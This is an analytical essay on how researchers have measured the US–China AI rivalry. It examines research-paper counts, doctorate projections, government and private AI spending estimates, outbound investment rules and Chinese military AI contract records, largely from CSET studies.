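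GovAI's web page for Ding's report also lists coverage in MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post. In Fortune, Vanian presented Ding as a counterpoint to the conventional wisdom and reported his fear that misinformation could lead the United States to overreact. In one of the article's examples, people cited a Chinese database of more than a billion facial images as proof of China's lead, although the FBI had access to a database of over 640 million. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* likewise used Ding's work to suggest that anxiety about China's AI might be excessive.

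Ten months before Vanian's profile, Fortune (2018) had covered a book with the opposite view, *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China. Fortune summarized Lee's thesis as a forecast that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

### The Foreign Affairs essay

Ding answered Lee in November 2018 with *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review essay in *Foreign Affairs* written with Zwetsloot and Toner. They admired Lee's account of Chinese technology companies but thought he had exaggerated China's advantages over the United States. They also noted how quickly the idea of a race had spread. Google had returned fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016, and returned more than 50,000 when they wrote.

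Lee's forecast depended on the claims that the hard work of AI research was mostly done, so success would now go to the entrepreneurs who applied it, and that the quantity of data had become more important than elite talent. Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that deep learning, the method behind recent progress, had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations and was still doing so. If so, American strength in fundamental research would remain valuable.

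They accepted that China had more data but questioned its usefulness. A data set mostly helps with questions about its own subject, so records of what Chinese consumers read or buy would do little to change the military balance, for example. This objection is relevant to Ding's index too, which treats phone users as a general resource for AI. People inside Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had also revealed that the company struggled to combine data from its own departments.

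The essay was equally skeptical about Chinese state spending. Other analysts had cited a $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund as evidence of China's edge. The fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while South Korea's Samsung had put nearly $27 billion into its semiconductor business in 2017 alone.

The three reviewers feared that exaggerating China's strength would encourage zero-sum thinking, which Lee himself warned against in his last chapter. They thought a return to a Cold War mindset could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous technology by mistake. Open Philanthropy raised similar concerns about accidents and arms races two months later, when it explained its grant to CSET. But the reviewers' essay did not oppose competition itself, and it supported more funding for basic research and measures against illicit technology transfer.

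Ding's argument about China's weaknesses could go out of date as China improved. His warning about accidents does not depend on China being weak, and if anything it matters more when two rivals are close. Readers who remembered only that China was behind would have lost their reason for calm once the gap narrowed. Ding's later work moved away from comparing who invents more, and *China's AI Implementation Gap* argues that the ability to spread AI through an economy deserves more attention.

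He also doubted that better measurement alone would stop talk of an AI race. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he recalled a leaked National Security Council memo that proposed centralizing America's 5G telephone network, partly on the grounds that China was leading in AI, though it did little to connect the two subjects. Ding concluded that whatever China's real capabilities, important people would treat it as a "bogeyman" or a wake-up call to justify policies they already wanted.

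## Counting Chinese AI papers, citations and graduates

Only one of the eight proxies in Ding's index measured finished research, and it covered a single conference. CSET has tried to count almost all published AI research. Its data team merges records from several databases of scientific papers, picks out the papers about AI and credits them to countries. China now leads on most of the resulting totals, but the size of the lead, the year it began and sometimes which country leads depend on how the team counts.

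### Merging databases and assigning countries

No database of scientific papers is complete. In 2020 CSET combined three large ones: Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, reported that Microsoft's database held 90 percent of the AI papers in the combined set, while Web of Science held 48 percent. The year in which China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers shifted by one to three years depending on the database.

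Most papers appear in more than one database, sometimes with different publication years, so the team has to remove duplicates to avoid counting papers twice, without merging records of different papers. In 2020 it treated two records as the same paper if they matched on at least three of six items: title, abstract, year, authors' last names, list of references, and DOI (a code that identifies a paper). ETO now accepts a match on any two of title, abstract, references and DOI, or on one of these plus the year or the authors' names. It chose this rule by testing alternatives on pairs of records checked by hand.

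CSET later added China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major Chinese-language database, because totals with and without it can differ, as CSET's *Counting AI Research* explained. The corpus now holds more than 280 million records, but ETO says that it and many other organizations outside China have lost access to many journals based there. A difference between old and new CSET totals could therefore come from a lost source rather than a change in Chinese research.

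CSET credits a paper to the countries where its authors' institutions are located, so a Chinese citizen working at Stanford adds to the American total. In 2020 it counted papers with authors at both Chinese and American institutions for neither country, but it now counts them once for each.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

Searching for terms such as "machine learning" misses papers whose titles and abstracts use only obscure technical vocabulary, and the best search terms change over time. CSET therefore trained a classifier to identify AI papers. James Dunham, Jennifer Melot and Dewey Murdick described it in a 2020 paper, *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*.

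The training labels came from arXiv, a website where researchers, mainly in computer science, mathematics and physics, post their papers. Authors tag their papers by subject, and volunteer editors correct the tags. The team took SciBERT, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had trained on scientific literature, trained it further to recognize papers with AI tags, and ran it on papers from the other databases. This method relies on a large group of specialists to judge what counts as AI, and CSET can retrain the classifier as those specialists tag new papers.

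Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, report that the original model had 83 percent precision and 85 percent recall. In other words, 83 percent of the papers it labeled as AI had an AI tag, and it found 85 percent of the papers with such a tag. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 84 percent. A newer model, trained on many more papers, has 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall.

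These errors partly cancel in a country's total, because false positives offset papers the classifier misses. The measured total equals the true total times recall divided by precision. For the original model this factor is 0.85 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.02, so a country with 1,000 AI papers would be credited with about 1,024. If the error rates are the same for every country, the ratio between two countries doesn't change. But if recall were only 75 percent for Chinese papers, 1,000 of them would be counted as about 904, and China would seem to be 12 percent behind a country with the same output.

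CSET can't check whether the error rates are equal, because nobody has labeled the papers in the merged corpus by hand. The accuracy figures come from arXiv, where 25 percent of papers list an American institution and 9 percent a Chinese one, compared with 13 and 39 percent in the merged corpus. The test is therefore less informative about Chinese papers than about American ones.

Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods to the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward to see how much the choice of method changes the results. The last column is calculated from their rounded shares.

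| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese institution | With an American institution | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 3.4 |
| Automatic subject categories | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 3.2 |
| Classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 2.7 |
| Clusters of papers linked by citations | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 2.7 |

China is far ahead under every method, but its share varies by nine percentage points while the American share hardly changes. About 5 million papers counted as AI under at least one method, but only 595,000 did under all four. The keyword search also covers Chinese text, which the classifier can't process, and this may explain part of the difference.

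The classifier found 81 percent of the papers from leading AI conferences, more than any of the other methods, while keywords found 50 percent. Some of the papers it rejected were arguably not about AI, such as a 2013 study of the anonymous online marketplace Silk Road.

### When China caught up

A simple count gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough, so CSET's comparisons focus on highly cited papers. Three of these comparisons each give a different year for when China matched or passed the United States.

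| CSET comparison | Highly cited means | How CSET found AI papers | Papers with authors in both countries | China level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* | Top 1% | Classifier | Counted for neither | 2018 |
| *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* | Top 5% | Citation clusters | Counted for both | 2019 |
| *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output* | Top 10% | Classifier | Counted for both | 2016 |

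Murdick and colleagues noted that looser thresholds generally raise China's share, yet China reached parity in the top 1 percent before the top 5 percent. Differences in method other than the threshold must therefore explain part of the gap between the dates.

The dates also vary by field. In the top 1 percent, Murdick and colleagues found that China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but that the United States still led in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech and later produced chatbots. Officials who looked only at the overall figure would have missed that lead.

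CSET's comparison of top-5-percent papers covered 2010 to 2019, and China began that period with half the American output. CSET also counted papers at 13 leading AI conferences, where China's share rose from 13 to 31 percent while the American share slipped from 55 to 51 percent. So in 2019 the two countries were level in highly cited papers, but the United States was 20 percentage points ahead in papers that conference reviewers selected. China's strongest topics included computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses. The United States was strongest in new deep learning methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, and in AI ethics and safety.

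Ai2's *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, published in 2019, projected that China would pass the United States in the top 1 percent in 2025, seven years later than CSET's date. Murdick and colleagues traced the difference to how the institutes identified AI papers, assigned them to countries, and decided which papers with the same number of citations counted in the top 1 percent. Only 29 percent of the papers that either institute counted as AI appeared in both sets, and the two assigned different countries to 10 percent of articles. Ai2 also found that the growth in influential Chinese research had begun more than a decade before the government's 2017 AI plan, so the plan can't have started it.

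CSET's *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output* compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). ASPI divides credit for a joint paper among its authors' countries and finds AI papers by keyword. For 2018 to 2022, ASPI put China ahead in highly cited machine learning papers and the two countries about level in natural language processing. CSET put the United States ahead in both fields, although China led in AI overall. ASPI says its tracker measures a country's research intensity, not its current level in a technology.

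CSET's figures for joint papers can be used to estimate the size of China's lead. In 2021, Chinese–American collaborations made up 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers and about 17 percent of Chinese ones. Because these are the same papers, China must have had about 1.6 times (28 ÷ 17) as many highly cited papers as the United States. Excluding them raises the ratio to about 1.9 but hides how much of each country's highly cited work depended on the other. CSET says it doesn't treat its comparisons as a sole indicator of who is winning an "AI race".

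### How the leader changes with the measure

The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes newer figures in its Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends. The 2026 update covers English-language AI papers from 2019 to 2024. The figures in the following table come from that data, some of them calculated from the Almanac's totals and averages.

| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
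|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 459,932 | 261,681 | China, by 76% |
| Papers in the most-cited tenth | 59,577 | 43,026 | China, by 38% |
| Total citations | 10.3 million | 8.9 million | China, by 16% |
| Share of the country's papers in the most-cited tenth | 13.0% | 16.4% | United States |
| Citations per paper | 22.3 | 33.9 | United States |
| Citations per paper in the most-cited tenth | 114.8 | 152.6 | United States |

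China leads on every total, while the United States leads on every average. Totals are a better guide to how many capable AI researchers a country has, and averages are a better guide to how influential its typical paper is. A low average can also result from growth, since a country that adds many new researchers will add many ordinary papers. Chinese output grew by 119 percent between 2019 and 2024, and American output grew by 35 percent.

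The leader may also change if we count only citations from abroad. In CSET's study of 2010 to 2019, highly cited Chinese papers received 35 percent of their citations from outside China. If that share still holds, China's papers in the most-cited tenth have received about 2.4 million foreign citations. The equivalent American papers have 6.6 million citations in total, so the United States would lead if more than about 37 percent of them came from abroad. CSET found that the United States led in international citations, which it attributed to closer ties with other major AI producers. A large research community naturally cites itself often, so citation totals partly measure the size of the community, and heavy citation at home doesn't prove that the work is weak.

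The pattern also varies between fields of AI. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, China wrote 19 percent of papers on autonomy, a field that includes self-driving vehicles, and the United States wrote 18 percent. Each country wrote about 26 percent of the most-cited tenth of those papers. In medical uses of AI, the United States led China by 21 percent to 15 percent.

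### Stanford's AI Index

CSET's counts reached a much wider audience through Stanford's annual AI Index. The edition current in mid-2020 relied mainly on a method from the publisher Elsevier, while the 2022 to 2024 editions took their publication counts from CSET's merged corpus. Since 2025, the Index has used OpenAlex, an open database of scientific papers, with a different program to pick out AI papers. ETO also draws on OpenAlex, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

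Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributed 17.8 percent of AI publications in computer science in 2024 to China and 7.3 percent to the United States, with the country unknown for another 39.3 percent. Stanford HAI thought the recent jump in the unknown share probably came from changes in the data. If so, some of the three-point fall in the American share that year may not be real. The report also counted 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, which makes it harder to argue that China leads only in quantity.

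Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) republishes the counts for 2016 to 2024, with a note that they cover only papers with an English title or abstract. CSET (2026) has released its classifiers' output for OpenAlex papers, so outsiders can check the classifications.

### Chinese-language papers and unpublished work

ETO's AI totals exclude papers with neither an English title nor an English abstract, so the totals understate how much Chinese researchers write. Adding these papers would probably widen China's lead in number of papers and lower its average citations, since few foreign researchers would read or cite them.

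Unpublished research probably biases the comparison in the other direction. Academic institutions wrote 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but in 2025 industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models and academia produced one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most resource-intensive models or the data they trained them on. The United States released 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30, despite trailing well behind China in papers. Paper counts are therefore poor evidence of who has the best AI systems. They also leave out secret military work, and ETO says it cannot know how much of it exists. ETO's data for the latest two years may also be materially incomplete.

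### The doctorate projection

CSET also tried to measure the supply of future researchers. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) counted doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), including the health sciences. American universities awarded 18,289 in 2000, twice as many as Chinese universities. China was ahead by 2007, and in 2019 it awarded 49,498 while the United States awarded 33,759. The paper projected that in 2025 China would award 77,179 and the United States 39,959.

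For China, they found that every 100 students entering a STEM doctoral program had corresponded to about 93 graduates six years later, and they applied this ratio to the 83,134 students who entered in 2019. The US government doesn't publish matching figures for entrants, so for the United States they assumed that graduates would increase by 2.85 percent a year, the recent growth rate of new enrollments. The Chinese ratio could fall if rapid expansion harmed teaching, but China would still produce more graduates than the United States unless the ratio dropped below about 48 per 100 entrants.

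China's lead is therefore fairly safe, but its size depends on whom we count. The last row of the table below is calculated from the authors' figures.

| Projected doctorates, 2025 | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, including health sciences | 77,179 | 39,959 | 1.9 |
| STEM, without health sciences | 59,053 | 35,622 | 1.7 |
| Science and engineering, including social sciences | 61,326 | 49,538 | 1.2 |
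| STEM, leaving out international students in the United States | 77,179 | 23,256 | 3.3 |
| STEM, counting three-quarters of those international students | 77,179 | 35,783 | 2.2 |

The authors' summary gives a ratio of more than three to one, which assumes that the 42 percent of American STEM doctorates that go to international students add nothing to American strength. Yet they called the ability to attract these students a key strategic advantage, and cited evidence that at least 75 percent of STEM doctoral graduates had stayed in the country for ten years or more. Counting three-quarters of the international students gives a ratio of about 2.2 to one, which is a more realistic comparison of the workforces. The three-to-one figure also includes international students in China's total, though they made up only about 7 percent of doctoral enrollment there.

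Later evidence on AI researchers supports counting those who stay in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. It found that 87 were still at American institutions and only 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities.

The projection is also an indirect measure of AI. Only 1,987 of the American doctorates in 2019 were in computer science, and the Chinese ministry's data doesn't list that field separately. China's medical total includes some clinical degrees and traditional Chinese medicine. On quality, the paper found that about 45 percent of China's doctoral graduates came from its most elite universities. Some studies suggested that most Chinese doctoral graduates in private companies did little or no research, but fewer than half of American doctoral graduates did research.

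Despite these qualifications, they concluded that the gap "could undermine U.S. long-term economic and national security", a sentence that Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021) repeated. The direction of the forecast has held up so far. ITIF's *America’s Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), from a Washington think tank, used official data from both countries and found that the number of doctorates was still growing faster in China. Voronoi's chart *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S* puts Chinese STEM doctorates in 2022 at over 50,000. That is compatible with the projection of 55,396 for that year, but too imprecise to test it.

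The American side of the comparison looks less secure than it did in 2021. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, although the country still has more of them than any other. If fewer foreign students come to the United States or stay after graduating, the realistic ratio will move from about two to one toward the three to one in the paper's summary.

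## Estimating Chinese spending on AI

The best-known estimate of Chinese spending on AI came from General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force. In July 2018 she told an Air Force Association breakfast that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method, so nobody outside the Air Force could check the estimate the way anyone with the right databases can check a count of papers or graduates. She also did not say that the money was for research or came from the government.

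Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper, traced how commentators turned her figure into a government research budget. A year after the speech, for example, an opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research. That comparison sets all Chinese AI spending, by anyone and for any purpose, against one American department's research budget.

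A much larger figure was for government guidance funds, through which Chinese officials invest in companies alongside other investors. ITIF's *Chinese Government-backed Investment Funds Aim to Control $1.7 Trillion* (February 2019) noted that $1.7 trillion equaled a third of the assets in the global private equity market. But that amount was a target, and it covered every industry the funds supported.

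### Public research spending in 2018

Acharya and Arnold began with the Chinese finance ministry's report for 2018, which put central and local government spending on science and technology at 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion). Because the report has no line for AI, they took the lines for research and development, estimated what share of two well-documented programs went to AI, and applied those shares to the totals.

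To estimate spending on basic research, they used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for AI terms and found 1,268 grants, which received 3.1 percent of the money. In the foundation's own statistics for its main program, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included.

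For applied research and development, they read 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 sub-projects. Under a strict test, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or a specific AI method, 22 sub-projects counted as AI. Under a generous test that also included robots, autonomy and anything "smart", 85 did. The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so they divided each program's money equally among its sub-projects. They estimated that AI received 3 percent of the money under the strict test and 13 percent under the generous one, then lowered the 13 to 10 because much of that money probably paid for hardware.

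The military estimate is much weaker. The ministry's total included 308.8 billion yuan that it did not assign to any published line. Earlier scholars had presumed that some such money was military. Acharya and Arnold counted all of it as military to get a ceiling and assumed that 60 percent paid for research. They then assumed that 1 to 10 percent of the research money went to AI, since they had no evidence that the armed forces favored AI more than civilian agencies did.

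| Public research and development, 2018 | Total (billion yuan) | Share for AI | AI spending (billion yuan) | AI spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 |
| Military | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | 0.3–2.7 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 | 2.0–8.4 |

The paper expressed low to moderate confidence that China spent "a few billion dollars" and more confidence that it did not spend tens of billions. Caution about the first claim is fair, because the calls for proposals ran from October 2018 to August 2019, so most were issued after the year being estimated, and the low end of the military range still treats all the unassigned money as military. The paper also converted yuan at the market rate. Chinese researchers usually cost less than American ones, so the money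 probably bought more research than the dollar figures suggest.

The second claim is much safer. Restoring the 13 percent figure would add only about $1.6 billion to the upper bound. Research and development spending in the ministry's published lines totaled $63.3 billion across all subjects, less than the $70 billion that commentators were attributing to AI alone. The government's flagship AI "megaproject" offered $126 million in its first call for proposals.

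The United States planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research in fiscal year 2020, and Bloomberg Government counted about $4 billion at the Pentagon. The total of about $5 billion falls within the range estimated for China, though China probably spent more than the United States on civilian AI and less on military AI. MIT Technology Review wrote that the numbers "directly oppose the prevailing narrative".

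The military half of this comparison deserves less trust than it received. The American figures are for a later year than the Chinese ones, and the Pentagon's AI research budget for fiscal 2019 was only about $1.4 billion, within the Chinese military range. The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) also objected that all AI is military AI, so separating military from civilian spending means little. That goes too far, since basic research grants do not field weapons, but given China's policy of military-civil fusion, a civilian label offers little assurance that the military will not use the research. The South China Morning Post reported that a later CSET study, based on Chinese military contracts, suggested the two armed forces might be spending similar amounts on AI.

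### What guidance funds are

Acharya and Arnold left guidance funds out of their estimate because the funds buy shares in businesses, which spend only part of the money on research. CSET later examined the funds in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy 2021), which draws on hundreds of Chinese-language documents, including audits, interviews and press reports.

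A central or local agency creates a fund, sets a fundraising target and usually supplies 20 to 30 percent of it. The fund's managers raise the rest from outside investors. Chinese officials call this money "social capital", which sounds private, though many of the investors are state-owned companies and banks. To attract them, the government may give up its own interest or absorb their losses. Some funds invest directly in companies or industrial parks, while others put money into smaller funds that choose the companies.

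By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43 percent of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020) gives a similar figure of nearly 4.7 trillion yuan for the end of 2019, but describes it as a total on paper.

Funds did not always invest the money they raised, or invest it well. In 2018 China's National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Shandong's auditors reported that managers had put nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance money into loans and asset management plans. Some regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies. Funds meant for young companies mostly invested in established ones. A state financial newspaper found that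 only a quarter of investments went to seed or start-up stage businesses.

Luong and colleagues thought the model was very likely better than the subsidies it partly replaced, and they saw some professionally managed funds raising money and investing it successfully. They did not conclude that the funds had failed. Their evidence is tilted toward misuse, because auditors look for it and journalists write about it. The gap between the funds' targets and the money they raised does not depend on those anecdotes.

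### From an announced total to money spent on AI

In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Acharya and Arnold worked out how much of the announced money could have reached AI in one year. They listed 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or other strategic technologies.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announced targets of the 48 funds | | $628 billion |
| Money raised by late 2018 | At most a third of the target | $209 billion |
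| Money invested in 2018 | A fifth of what the funds held | About $40 billion |
| Money invested in AI businesses | 5 to 20 percent | $2–8 billion |

This leaves about 1 percent of the headline figure, and the authors suspected that the true amount was lower still. They assumed that the funds invest one-fifth of their money a year, the rate of the "Big Fund" for semiconductors, which invested unusually fast. Many funds plan to invest over as long as ten years, and at a tenth a year the result falls to between $1 billion and $4 billion. However, they also assumed that the 48 funds had raised a smaller share of their targets than the 43 percent that CSET later found for all funds. Using 43 percent raises the result to about $3 billion to $11 billion.

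The calculation also counts money from outside investors. If governments contributed only the usual 20 to 30 percent, they invested between about $0.4 billion and $2.4 billion of their own money in AI, though state-owned companies supplied much of the rest. Even the highest figures for guidance funds and research add up to about $16 billion, less than a quarter of $70 billion.

### Private investment by country

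Government money is only part of the comparison. In 2020 CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* measured venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions involving AI companies not listed on a stock exchange. In 2019 these companies attracted nearly $40 billion in disclosed deals, and American companies received $25.2 billion of that, or 64 percent. Investment in Chinese companies had roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fallen almost to its 2015 level.

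*What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, a Brookings article on the CSET study, linked the investment boom to media claims that China was investing more than the United States. Figures from the research firm CB Insights are broadly consistent with CSET's. It found that Chinese startups received 11 percent of the money raised by AI startups worldwide in 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI start-ups are closing more funding deals*.

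Many buyers never disclose what they paid, and CSET thought the American and global markets could be twice as large as the public data showed. In the yearly series it still maintains, CSET fills each gap with the median value of similar deals, as Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* explains. The median keeps one giant deal from inflating every estimate, but it can make the total too low. If five known deals were worth $2 million, $3 million, $5 million, $10 million and $80 million, five undisclosed deals would add $25 million at the median of $5 million, or $100 million at the mean of $20 million. Small deals probably stay secret more often than large ones, which is a reason to use the median.

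CSET's other choices also affect the ranking. Including mergers and acquisitions lowers China's share considerably. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) points out that the series omits companies' own research and capital spending, government money, and all publicly traded companies. The series therefore leaves out most of what Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent spend on AI.

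### American investors and the outbound rule

By early 2023 the Biden administration was preparing to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. In February CSET published *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, in which Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong used the business database Crunchbase to examine deals from 2015 to 2021. They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised.

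The 37 percent includes everything that Chinese and other investors put into the same deals, and Crunchbase does not show how much each investor contributed. If Americans supplied a quarter of the money in those deals, for instance, their share would be about $10 billion, or 9 percent of the total. Weinstein and Luong called American investment "limited" and gave more weight to the benefits that came with it, such as mentoring, contacts and a famous name. "Chinese AI companies are going to find the money regardless," Weinstein said in KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*.

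The press gave the total more prominence. Fox News ran a headline about American firms "pumping billions" into China's AI sector, though its article quoted the word "limited". The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the American portion was unclear. Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* then used CSET's figures to explain why the government might act.

President Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment in August 2023, and the Treasury asked for comments on how to carry it out. In *Outbound Investment Controls*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Schneider and Hauser (2023) discussed how the controls had become "so narrow". The Treasury's final rule took effect in January 2025. It bars Americans from investing in Chinese AI systems meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, and in models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ computing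 operations, a scale only the largest models reach. It also requires them to notify the Treasury about deals involving some less sensitive systems.

Weinstein and Luong had asked for clear objectives and a pilot program to collect data, because the government could not yet track these investments. The notification requirement provides that data, and the rule's narrow scope fits their advice to be cautious. But these similarities don't show that officials acted on the study, and industry had its own reasons to lobby for a narrow rule.

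There is better evidence that people in the debate used the work. Dezenski (2024) cited it in *Statement for the Record*. In February 2024, Luong testified before a commission that advises Congress on China and urged the Treasury to scope its program carefully (Luong 2024, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Both statements came after the executive order, so they could have influenced only the later rule.

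The debate also drew on numbers other than CSET's. Awan (2023) argued for controls in *A call for overdue action to rein in outbound investment*, citing a count of 243 American investors and 474 Chinese companies. A House committee investigated venture firms and found that five had put about $154 million into AI companies that supported the Chinese military or its contractors, according to Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*. CSET's study probably sharpened an argument that was already under way, and it gave supporters of controls a large number that CSET had carefully qualified.

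### The comparison in 2026

The gap between American and Chinese private investment in AI has widened since CSET's first study. Chinese AI companies closed 1,408 venture deals in 2021, 917 in 2024 and just over 1,000 in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026), while American deal value kept growing. Venture investment from 2012 to 2024 totaled $598 billion in the United States and $276 billion in China, a ratio of about 2.2, according to OECD data in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Stanford put the ratio for private investment in 2025 alone at 23.

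Chinese state money narrows that gap but is unlikely to close it. If guidance funds still held the $672 billion they had raised by 2020, invested a fifth of it in a year and put a fifth of that into AI, AI companies would receive about $27 billion. Adding this to the $12.4 billion of Chinese private AI investment in 2025 would lower the American advantage from 23 to one to about seven to one. These assumptions are generous, since the funds have spent some of that money and local governments are short of cash. Luong testified that guidance funds raised 35 percent less in 2022 than in 2021.

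China has also created funds specifically for AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a state fund of $8.2 billion for AI startups. If it invests as fast as the semiconductor fund did, it will spend about $1.6 billion a year.

The largest sums now come from technology companies that build data centers. RAND contrasts tens of billions of dollars from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance with the $100 billion to $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project. Stargate's upper figure is also an announced total and needs the same discounting as a Chinese guidance fund's. Company plans from early 2025 allow a closer comparison. Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI, while Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in a single fiscal year.

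Money also buys different things in the two countries, because American export controls lead China to spend some of its money on less efficient hardware or on building substitutes. RAND's analysts still expected state support and private competition to keep China "at least a close second" in AI, despite its much smaller budgets.

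## What contract records show about the Chinese military's use of AI

Purchase records can show what China's armed forces, the PLA, get for their money, which spending totals don't reveal. The PLA and the state-owned companies that build its weapons post many of their needs online and announce who won the contracts, and CSET has published a series of studies of these notices since 2021. A notice can list the product, buyer, seller and price, so it is often better evidence of what the PLA wants than an officer's article about future war. But notices of secret purchases give few details, and a product that its maker calls "intelligent" may contain very little AI.

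### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) started with 66,207 notices from PLA units and defense companies, published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contract awards, so descriptions of the sample as 66,000 records and as 21,000 contracts are both correct. The other notices included price inquiries, invitations to bid and changes to earlier notices.

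| Step | Notices left |
|---|---|
| All notices | 66,207 |
| Contract awards | 21,086 |
| Awards with public details | 18,354 |
| Awards with one of 14 keywords in the name | 523 |
| Awards the researchers judged to be about AI or autonomy | 343 |

The keywords included "intelligent", "unmanned", "autonomous" and "learning". The researchers chose broad words to avoid missing contracts, then read the 523 results and threw out 180, such as contracts for military education and automatic drilling equipment. They kept off-the-shelf drones, intelligent weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution. They admitted that they couldn't tell what machine learning, if any, was used in most of the vehicles that sellers described as intelligent. A stricter definition would therefore leave fewer than 343 contracts. But the search would also have missed AI systems with uninformative names.

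The 343 AI contracts make up 1.9 percent of the public awards, but the share varies by buyer. The PLA's five service branches, such as the navy and the ground force, awarded 188 AI contracts out of 3,726, or 5 percent. The other buyers, mostly state-owned defense companies, awarded 155 out of 14,628, or about 1 percent. The low AI share is not surprising, because the awards cover everything from toilet seats and ball bearings to combat drones.

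### What the armed forces bought

Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the 343 contracts by hand into seven applications. They then gave Elicit, a research tool that runs on a language model, some of their labels as examples and had it label the contracts too. Its labels matched theirs half the time. After one of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, agreement rose to 62 percent, and the researchers settled the rest using their own judgment. The low agreement may reflect a weak model or ambiguous contracts, but either way the smaller categories are too uncertain to rank. The last row below is the remainder.

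| Application | Contracts | Share | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | "Drone swarm targets", about $900,000 |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | 18% | Software for processing text in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | A packaging system for bullets, $275,000 |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | A jamming drone, $160,000 |
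| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A drone simulation and training center, $630,000 |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A decision model for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | 4% | A database of typical targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | 12% | |

The PLA was therefore buying AI for several military purposes in 2020, but CSET's executive summary describes AI as "a small fraction of overall purchasing activity." The summary also credits the Chinese military with "extraordinary progress" in procuring AI, a phrase The Record repeated in its headline, *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*. The sample better supports the claim about AI's small share, because it covers only eight months of a single year and can't measure progress.

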